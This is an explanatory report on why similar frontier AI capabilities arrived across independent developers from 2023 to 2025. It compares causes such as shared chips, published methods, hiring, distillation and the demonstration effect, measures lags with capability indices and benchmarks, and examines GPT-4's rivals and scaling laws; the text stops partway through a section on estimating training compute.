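# Parallel arrival of similar frontier AI capabilities across independent developers, 2023 to 2025

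## What arrived in parallel, and the possible causes

Between 2023 and 2025, companies in the United States, China and Europe released AI systems of similar ability within months of one another. On 20 January 2025, for example, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each released a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The American company OpenAI had introduced the first widely known model of that kind, o1-preview, four months earlier and had said little about how it trained the model.

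Parallel arrival means that several developers reach a similar capability within about a year of one another, whatever the cause. The lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Anyone who wants to lengthen or shorten the lags needs to know why they have been so short. If rivals keep up because they buy the same chips, a government can slow some of them by restricting sales. If they keep up by reading each other's papers, secrecy would slow them more. If knowing that something can be done is enough, very little would help except keeping the achievement itself secret.

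### The vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To write an answer, the model picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Developers first pretrain such a model on an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next fragment slightly better. The model learns a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge this way because both help with prediction. Post-training then makes the model useful to people. Staff write examples of good answers, people choose between pairs of answers, and in reinforcement learning the model tries many answers and the training program adjusts it towards those that earn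 a higher reward, such as a correct solution to an equation. A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them, so a developer might get a third of that. More compute tends to produce a better model, regularly enough that companies plan their spending around it. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a follower can often match last year's leader on a smaller budget.

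A frontier model is one at or near the best measured general capability when its developer releases it. Claims that one model matched another usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, such as competition mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software. Benchmark scores can mislead because a model may have memorized answers during training. A benchmark also stops distinguishing good models once they all score nearly full marks, and two models with the same mathematics score may differ widely in other abilities.

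Customers of a closed model send it text and get text back over the internet, while the parameters stay on the company's own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them, study them and train them further. Both kinds of access make distillation possible, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer might put several hundred thousand questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own large, expensive models into small, cheap ones, but distilling another developer's model causes disputes.

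### Six causes and the evidence each would leave

Rival developers share many inputs. Most train on chips designed by Nvidia, use text from the same public web and rely on the same free software, and they raise money from an overlapping set of investors and cloud companies. If these shared inputs explain parallel arrival, developers' capabilities should track their budgets. Developers that obtain a new generation of chips at the same time should improve at about the same time, even if they know nothing of each other's work, and a developer that cannot get the chips should fall behind. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China make it possible to check this.

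Published methods are techniques that anyone can use from papers, code or released model weights. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design these language models build on, in a 2017 paper. If publication explains a match, the follower should catch up after the paper appears, with a delay roughly as long as it takes to test the method and scale it up. Companies with no personal ties to the leader should do about as well as those with many. Followers should also stall when the leader keeps the decisive step secret. They did not stall for long after o1, so either the step had already been published or it reached them another way.

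Papers leave out a lot, such as which ideas failed and how to keep ten thousand chips working together for three months. Researchers take that knowledge with them when they change employers. If hiring explains why one developer matched another, the follower's capabilities should jump after it hires those researchers, it should be strongest in the areas they used to work on, and an equally well-funded company without such recruits should take longer to catch up. Funding complicates the comparison because investors give most freely to founders with a famous former employer, so a young company's quick progress may owe as much to its funding as to its know-how.

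Copying includes distilling a rival's model and, at the extreme, stealing its code or weights. The telltale sign of copying is that the follower repeats the leader's quirks. It may use the same stock phrases, give the same wrong answer to a question with many possible wrong answers, or even claim to be the leader's model when a user asks its name. The follower's new ability should also appear only after the leader's outputs became available, and a leader that hides its model's intermediate steps should be harder to copy than one that shows them. Shared quirks can also arise without copying, which weakens them as evidence. People have posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web since late 2022, so a developer that collects web text will pick up some of them without ever querying the model. Two models may also share a mistake because both trained on the same mistaken page.

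The demonstration effect is the help a rival gets from learning that a goal can be reached, without being told how. People often explain it by comparison with the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes on 6 May 1954, and in the usual telling several others did it within two years because he had shown them that they could. CU Boulder's *Breaking 4* (2025) likewise treats the run as the moment that opened new possibilities for male athletes. The equivalent in AI would be a research director who has been spreading staff and chips over five uncertain projects, hears that a competitor has made one of them work, and drops the other four. Even a brief announcement removes the worst fear, that two years of effort will lead nowhere. If this happened, rivals should have shifted their resources soon after the leader's announcement, and their methods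 might well differ from the leader's, since they had to work them out themselves.

The running story is less reliable than its popularity suggests. A forum comment in *The 4 Minute Mile Effect* calls it a myth. According to the comment, two other runners had lowered the record to 4:01.4 between 1942 and 1945, the record then stood because the war interrupted athletics, and Bannister made his attempt when he did because he expected a rival, John Landy, to succeed that same year. Landy ran his own sub-four-minute mile six weeks after Bannister's, and if he was already that close, Bannister's example did little to help him. A forum comment is weak evidence, but Heldman's *Self-Experimentation and the Four-Minute Mile* cites a 1909 newspaper headline that fits it. The headline had milers already trying for "Four Flat", even though many scientists said it could not be done.

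A burst of successes after the first one looks the same whether the first success encouraged the followers or they were about to succeed anyway. To tell which happened, we need to know how close the rivals were just before the first success. This is true of language models as well as runners, but it is harder to find out for language models because runners' times are public and companies do not publish their unfinished training runs.

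Independent convergence means that developers find the same solution without drawing on each other's results. Showing this requires dated evidence that work began before the leader's release, such as earlier papers, code or a training run already under way. The solutions should also agree in outline but differ in detail, as when two people write the same program separately.

Sociologists studied parallel discovery long before language models existed. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including Newton's and Leibniz's calculus. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) called such cases "multiples". In 1961 he had proposed that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple, including those that appear to have a single discoverer (quoted in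 *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His multiples are independent rediscoveries, in which the later finder did not know of the earlier result. In an informed rediscovery, the later finder knows that the result exists, perhaps knows something of how the other person reached it, and works out the rest. People have long disputed which of the two occurred in a given case. One of Merton's examples is J. L. Moreno, a pioneer of group psychotherapy, who would not accept that he and the psychologist Kurt Lewin had reached similar ideas separately, because some of Lewin's students had attended Moreno's workshops.

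Lists of famous cases show that fully independent rediscovery is possible but not how often it happens, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* The studies he reviews count cases against everything else in a field, and they find low rates. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a confidential database before they publish, which leaves a record of who was working on what. For about 2.9% of proteins, more than one team had independently modeled the same one. For American patents, formal disputes over who invented first suggest a rate nearer 0.02%.

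Those rates are for ordinary research, most of which only one team would ever have pursued. Clancy also concludes that duplication is relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will be big, and after ChatGPT succeeded, it was obvious to the industry that better language models were such an idea. The low base rates are therefore weaker evidence here than they first seem.

Another study in Clancy's review is more relevant to competition between countries. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides then grew less alike with each year of fighting, as scientists who no longer heard from each other began to work on different things. The finding is about choice of topic, not quality of results, so it applies only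 loosely to AI capabilities. Still, if Chinese and American developers have kept arriving at similar designs, it seems more likely that they were reading each other's work than that they were thinking alike in isolation.

### Independence as a matter of degree

In practice, a single release can create several of these causes at once. A company that releases a model with a technical report shows that the ability is achievable, publishes at least part of the method and makes the model's outputs available for others to train on, all on the same day. If the release is open-weight, a rival can also build directly on the parameters, which counts as using a published method where the licence allows it and starts to look like copying where it does not. A rival that catches up six months later could have used any of these, so release dates alone cannot show which causes were responsible.

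Few rival developers are fully dependent on the leader or fully independent of it. The most independent team would never have heard of the leader's result, but it is hard to imagine such a team in the industry after 2022, at least for the general goal of a capable chatbot. Next is a team that knows only that the approach works, then one that has also read the papers, then one that employs someone who helped build the original. The most dependent team trains on the original model's answers or holds its weights. A company's dependence can also vary across parts of the same model. It might design its own network, take its training recipe from a paper, and use some example answers that came from a competitor.

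The causes can also substitute for one another, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. In an invented example, a developer needs 18 months to match a leader unaided, 9 months with the leader's paper, 10 months with two of the leader's former engineers, and 8 months with both. The paper and the engineers together save ten months, but removing only the paper adds two months and removing only the engineers adds one, so each looks unimportant when judged this way. In this example, a government that blocked only one of the two channels would delay the developer by just a month or two, and a historian who found solid evidence for one channel could easily credit it with the whole saving.

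People often skip these difficulties and infer the cause from the resemblance. In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek released models with similar features within about a week. A blog post, monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days*, treated this as simultaneous invention with no copying involved. It argued that developers who start from the same architecture, the same scaling laws (the regular relation between compute and performance) and the same approach to tool use will build similar models. That may be true, but developers who share an architecture got it from the same literature, so the argument supports published methods as the cause more than independent invention. The post also offers no evidence against copying, which would produce similar features too.

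Release dates also reflect business decisions. Companies hold finished models back for safety tests or bring a launch forward because a competitor is about to announce something. The gap between two releases can therefore be longer or shorter than the gap between the times the two developers reached the same capability.

The sample also tends to leave out companies that tried and failed. Merton noticed that when several scientists make the same discovery independently, we usually don't know how many others worked on the problem without success. He concluded that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had yet properly identified. Studies of the companies that caught up with a leader have the same gap. A company that spent two years trying to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and then gave up could have bought the same chips, read the same papers and hired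 from the same places. Such companies seldom announce that they have failed, and without them it is easy to overrate whatever the successful ones had in common.

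## How close together the arrivals were

Measuring how many months one developer trails another requires a scale that covers models from several years, and few benchmarks remain useful that long. Most of the measurements below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI publishes. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model.

The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a commentator's post, explains, it assumes that each AI model has a single underlying capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In its usual form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

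score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models' capabilities can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It fixes the units by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

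### Working out a lag

For each day, Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese score on that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

R1's lag behind the leading American models depends on how it is measured. DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI scores it at 139.72. No leading American model had exactly that score. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released alongside o1-preview on 12 September 2024, scored 136.64, and the full o1 scored 142.67 on 17 December. The lag is 130 days if counted from o1-mini, the latest leading model that R1 outscored, and 34 days if counted from o1, the first to outscore R1. A straight line between the two American models reaches R1's score at the end of October, which gives a lag of 81 days. The trend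 line that Epoch fits through all the leading reasoning models gives 67 days.

Epoch's published minimum lag for China is four months, so Epoch seems to count from the older model, which gives the longest of these answers. I don't think any of the four is wrong. They differ because the frontier advances in steps and a follower's model usually falls between two of them.

The lag also changes abruptly over time. On 19 January 2025, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-V3, at 133.12, and the last American leader it had matched was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 213 days old. R1 cut the lag to 130 days the next day. The lag then grew by a day every day until the next Chinese advance. An average over all days therefore includes long stretches in which the followers had not released anything.

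The table below gives a shorter and a longer count for each of several releases, calculated from scores Epoch published in September 2026. The shorter count starts from the first leading model to score at least as high as the follower, and the longer count starts from the last leading model to score lower.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta (US) | 23 July 2024 | 128.97 | 33–71 |
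| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 26 December 2024 | 133.12 | 105–189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | 34–130 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral (France) | 7 May 2025 | 135.33 | 237–321 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 9 July 2025 | 146.91 | 84–100 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 25 July 2025 | 144.77 | 100–116 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | 6 November 2025 | 146.11 | 204–220 |

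All seven fall within a year, so all count as parallel arrivals. Mistral's model was furthest behind, even though it was the company's highest-scoring model of those Epoch rated in 2025. Moonshot's model scored only about a point higher than Alibaba's but came out more than three months later, so its lag was about twice as long.

Some of these lags are too short for a follower to have started from nothing when the leader released its model. A pretraining run can take 100 days, and before that a developer has to obtain chips and prepare data. DeepSeek must have had, or been close to having, most of what it needed for R1 before September 2024.

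### China and the United States, open and closed models

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month lag was in matching GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch dates the match to May 2024. Every model at the top of the index during the whole period came from the United States.

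Even that date depends on the edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. In the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2, the Chinese model released in May 2024, is 1.6 points below GPT-4, too far to count as equal under the one-point rule. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June, is the first Chinese model within a point. The date moves by only a month, but the change shows how much a one-point tolerance matters when the scores are this uncertain.

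As of Epoch's analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it by about one point on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks smaller. Epoch AI puts it at three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months from January to May 2026. One reason the two gaps differ, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, is that the best open-weight models were not always Chinese. In July 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was well ahead of any Chinese model on the index.

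Another reason is that the rule for catching up is generous. For the 2026 figure, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The open model therefore only had to be close enough that the older leader was not clearly better. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the gap grew from four months to six.

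The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how generously the follower's scores are interpreted.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching or beating an open-weight model's score and the open model's weights becoming public. He uses scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at release and R1 was 130 days behind. These figures match the longer counts in the table above, although the index and the rule are both different. Two later Moonshot models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were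 95 and 64 days behind.

By December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, and the best Chinese one was about three months behind. In 2024, the American open-weight models had been ahead of the Chinese ones. A developer's nationality and its openness are therefore separate factors, even though they have mostly coincided.

### How often the lead changed

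The lags between leading American companies were even shorter. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, by Epoch AI's count. The next longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

In the September 2026 scores, many of the changes in the lead are OpenAI replacing its own model. For example, it led with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession before Google took over with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, the lead passed from one company to another only eight times, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it.

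Several of the changes are also too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.32 points, but Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so we can't tell from the scores which model was better. The scores do support the weaker claim that Anthropic had reached about the same level 352 days after OpenAI.

### The conflicting readings of 2026

By 2026, published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI models varied widely. Those in Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, were at the low end. Its 2025 edition compared models on Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same request. The best American model's rating was 9.3% above the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7% above it in February 2025. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*,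 the 2026 edition put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

On Epoch's index, the gap that month was about 10 points. Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model for most of March, scored 148.22, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led with 158.55. At 14 points a year, that gap is nearly nine months of progress.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models on cybersecurity tasks. It found that the best Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months. This is evidence that the lag is shrinking in cybersecurity, but not necessarily in other kinds of work.

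In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the US lead over China in AI had narrowed to 3%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind this figure, from LiveBench, a collection of questions and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The lead had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Even so, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

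Weeks later the gap looked very large. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* compares the leaders on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, or 28% fewer. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime and added benchmarks on which Chinese models did worse.

But the same two models were much closer on the company's other index, the Progress Index, where Raschka gives their scores as 368 and 337, a gap of about 8%. He puts the Chinese model three months behind. The company's data can therefore support either "28% behind" or "three months behind", which would give readers quite different impressions.

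### Why the measurements disagree

A percentage gap means little unless we know how hard the test was. Suppose that two models have capabilities of 140 and 150 and that every benchmark has a slope of 0.2, a number invented for this example. On an easy benchmark, with a difficulty of 130, the formula above gives them 88% and 98%. On a hard one, with a difficulty of 150, they get 12% and 50%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 38, though the models' capabilities are the same. On an index full of easy tests, the follower will therefore appear to have nearly caught up, and adding harder tests will widen the gap again without any change in the models.

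*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should use one set of benchmarks to compare all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Epoch's method partly gets around this problem by linking the eras through models tested on both old and new benchmarks. It still assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and it can only use results from benchmarks that people have run.

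Percentage gaps between Arena ratings are harder to interpret because the rating has no natural zero, so only differences in points matter. If the leader had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56% of the votes. Many of those votes are on requests that both models handle well, so two models can nearly tie on Arena and still differ greatly on difficult mathematics.

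The measured lag also depends on which tests are used, even when they are equally hard. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Tasks for software agents and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was strong in those areas but weak in advanced mathematics, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

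A lag in months depends on both the gap in points and the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that leading models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, and reasoning models by 14. A follower that stayed 7 points behind would have been 14 months behind at the slower rate and 6 months behind at the faster one. Part of the fall in Chinese lags after 2024 may therefore come from the leaders speeding up, which would shorten the lag without narrowing the gap in ability.

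Lags can also be measured forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The lags so far all look back, measuring the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag matters more to a government that wants to know how long an advantage will last. scaling01 estimated it for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, and the central estimates were between 8.5 and 11 months, roughly twice the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3. These estimates are extrapolated from a few releases, and I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

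### Release dates and tuned scores

A lag can differ by months depending on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of o3's score 204 days after the release, or 321 days after the announcement.

The right starting date depends on the cause we are investigating. Rivals could learn from o3's announcement in December that such results were possible, but they could not train on its outputs until they had access to it. A lag counted from release is therefore about right for studying distillation but too short for studying the demonstration effect.

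Companies also use models internally before they announce them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Anthropic's first public model with a comparable score, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about as high. Trailing developers have unreleased models too, but Epoch AI expects its estimate of the open-weight gap to be too small because the leading closed developers hold back their best models.

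Another reason to think so, according to Epoch, is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Their developers may be tuning them more aggressively to the public tests. If so, some of their apparent progress is only improvement at taking those tests.

Closed developers have had advantages of their own, most clearly on Arena. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let a few large companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and random error had given each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, half of the 40-point gap in the Arena example above.

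These two kinds of tuning push the measured gap in opposite directions. Tuning to public benchmarks makes open-weight followers look closer to the frontier, while private testing on Arena mostly favoured large companies, whose models, apart from Meta's, were usually closed. I don't know of a way to correct for both at once, so a gap of a few percent on any one leaderboard is weak evidence about who was ahead.

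### What "similar" can mean

Epoch's 90% intervals are mostly six to ten points wide for models from 2024 and around four points wide for the leading models of 2025. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes more than three months to move four points, so even for 2025 the index cannot reliably distinguish a follower two months behind from one that was level, though it can distinguish both from one ten months behind. The 2024 scores are much less precise, since six points was about a year's progress for models without reasoning training. On this evidence, "similar" means that two models would get about the same overall result on a broad set of tests, to within a few months of progress in 2025 and perhaps as much as a year in 2024.

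Two models with equal scores may be good at different things, as Kimi K3's mathematics results show. They may also make different mistakes or have learned their skills in different ways. One developer may spend more than another to get the same answer, because it needs a much larger model or far more written-out reasoning per question.

Usefulness is harder to judge from a score. R1 was at most 130 days behind on the index, but Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they consider Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If they are even roughly right, Chinese developers matched American test scores in early 2025 and took about another year and a half to match much of what customers were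 paying for.

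## GPT-4 and the models that matched it, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a clear lead. It answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while the best earlier score by another company's general language model was 70.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had built the model, yet at least five other developers roughly matched it within 16 months. GPT-4 is therefore a good test of whether secrecy protects a lead.

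### The order of arrival

In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, most rivals were still well behind. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported MMLU scores of 79.6% for Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection AI, 78.5% for Anthropic's Claude 2, 73.0% for xAI's Grok 1 and 68.0% for Meta's Llama 2.

The exception was Google's new model, Gemini Ultra, although its lead over GPT-4 on MMLU depended on how the models were tested. When both models saw five example questions and then answered directly, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. Google also had each model write out 32 reasoned answers to every question and use the consensus answer if there was a clear one. With this method, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3%. On competition mathematics, the two were 0.3 points apart.

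GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, well ahead of Gemini Ultra's 87.8%. But Google's researchers found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%. If so little training can close the gap, it is fair to call the two models about equal.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came next, in February 2024, with a score on Epoch AI's index just above GPT-4's. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was either DeepSeek-V2 in May or Alibaba's Qwen2-72B in June, depending on the edition of Epoch's scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B followed on 23 July. By then, matching the original GPT-4 no longer put a developer at the frontier. In Meta's own comparison on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1%, ahead of a January 2024 version of GPT-4 at 41.4% but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month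 before Llama, at 59.4%.

The table adds estimates of training compute from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 (announced) | 9 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
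| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 11 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 14 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Published details |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 15 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Published details |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and training text |

The four American models used amounts of compute within about a factor of three of each other. The two Chinese models used a twentieth and a seventh as much as GPT-4. Shared inputs alone cannot explain how they used so little.

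### What OpenAI withheld and what was already public

OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then adjusted using human feedback. The company did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or training method, or how it had assembled the data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

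Competitors could already have estimated GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI kept secret, from published figures. In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* listed the training compute of the largest models that developers had described publicly. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times as much. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about eight times as much again, so a competitor who assumed another increase of the same size would have arrived at roughly that figure.

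Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used prices and speeds to estimate the sizes of GPT-4's successors. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran much faster. Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, and GPT-4o at around 200 billion, an estimate he warns could be off by a factor of two.

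Llama 3.1 405B has less than a quarter of the parameters Erdil gives for GPT-4. It also uses every parameter for every token, instead of a mixture of experts, because Meta expected this to make training more stable. Meta still reached GPT-4's level, which suggests that the details OpenAI withheld were not essential to matching it.

### How scaling laws let a rival plan ahead

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and compute. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens in a test text. Better models have a lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

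Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore lowers the loss by roughly the same percentage wherever you start. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details of the network's shape made little difference. Kaplan and most of his colleagues worked at OpenAI, which published the result three years before GPT-4.

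A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a model with ten times the compute should be about 5.4 times larger and be trained on about 1.9 times as much text.

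*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected this advice. The team trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and about four times as much text. Chinchilla performed clearly better and took less compute to run. It was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3 and Gopher.

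A company that started planning after March 2022 could use the corrected rule to get more from each unit of compute than one that had settled on its design under the older rule. Erdil thinks this is one reason later models matched GPT-4 with far fewer parameters. He gives more weight to the demand for AI services after ChatGPT, since developers who expect to answer billions of requests have good reason to train a small model for longer.

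Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company used scaling laws to choose the size of its largest model and the amount of text to train it on. Before the main run, Meta trained small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. At each budget, a very small model cannot learn enough and a very large one gets too little text, so the loss is lowest in between. Meta fitted a line through these lowest points and extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

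Meta could not have taken its model size and token count from the literature. Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would have suggested about 580 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens for the same training compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenges the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. But a follower didn't need exact published numbers, because it could use the published method to fit its own. Meta also found that small errors in model size matter less as training compute grows.

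A forecast of the loss doesn't show how a model will score on an exam, so Meta added two more steps. It first related training compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers on a benchmark. It then related that probability to the percentage of questions answered correctly, using the small models and its older Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the finished model's score.

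OpenAI had similarly predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models, as the GPT-4 report described. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The fit used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems grouped by difficulty. These predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

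The trial runs take far less computing than the main one. Each of Meta's Nvidia H100 chips performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²² FLOP would occupy a thousand of them for about seven hours. A company can therefore estimate how good the final model will be, and whether it will reach a competitor's published score, before committing to months of training.

The forecast only holds for the company's own data and methods. Inflection-2 used about half of GPT-4's compute and scored seven points lower on MMLU. Its successor, Inflection-2.5, did better across a range of benchmarks, and Epoch AI assumes the two models used about the same compute. If the assumption is right, the improvement came from something other than more compute.

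### Estimating training compute

Outsiders usually estimate the compute of a training run with a simple formula, which *UberWeb* (2026) calls the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

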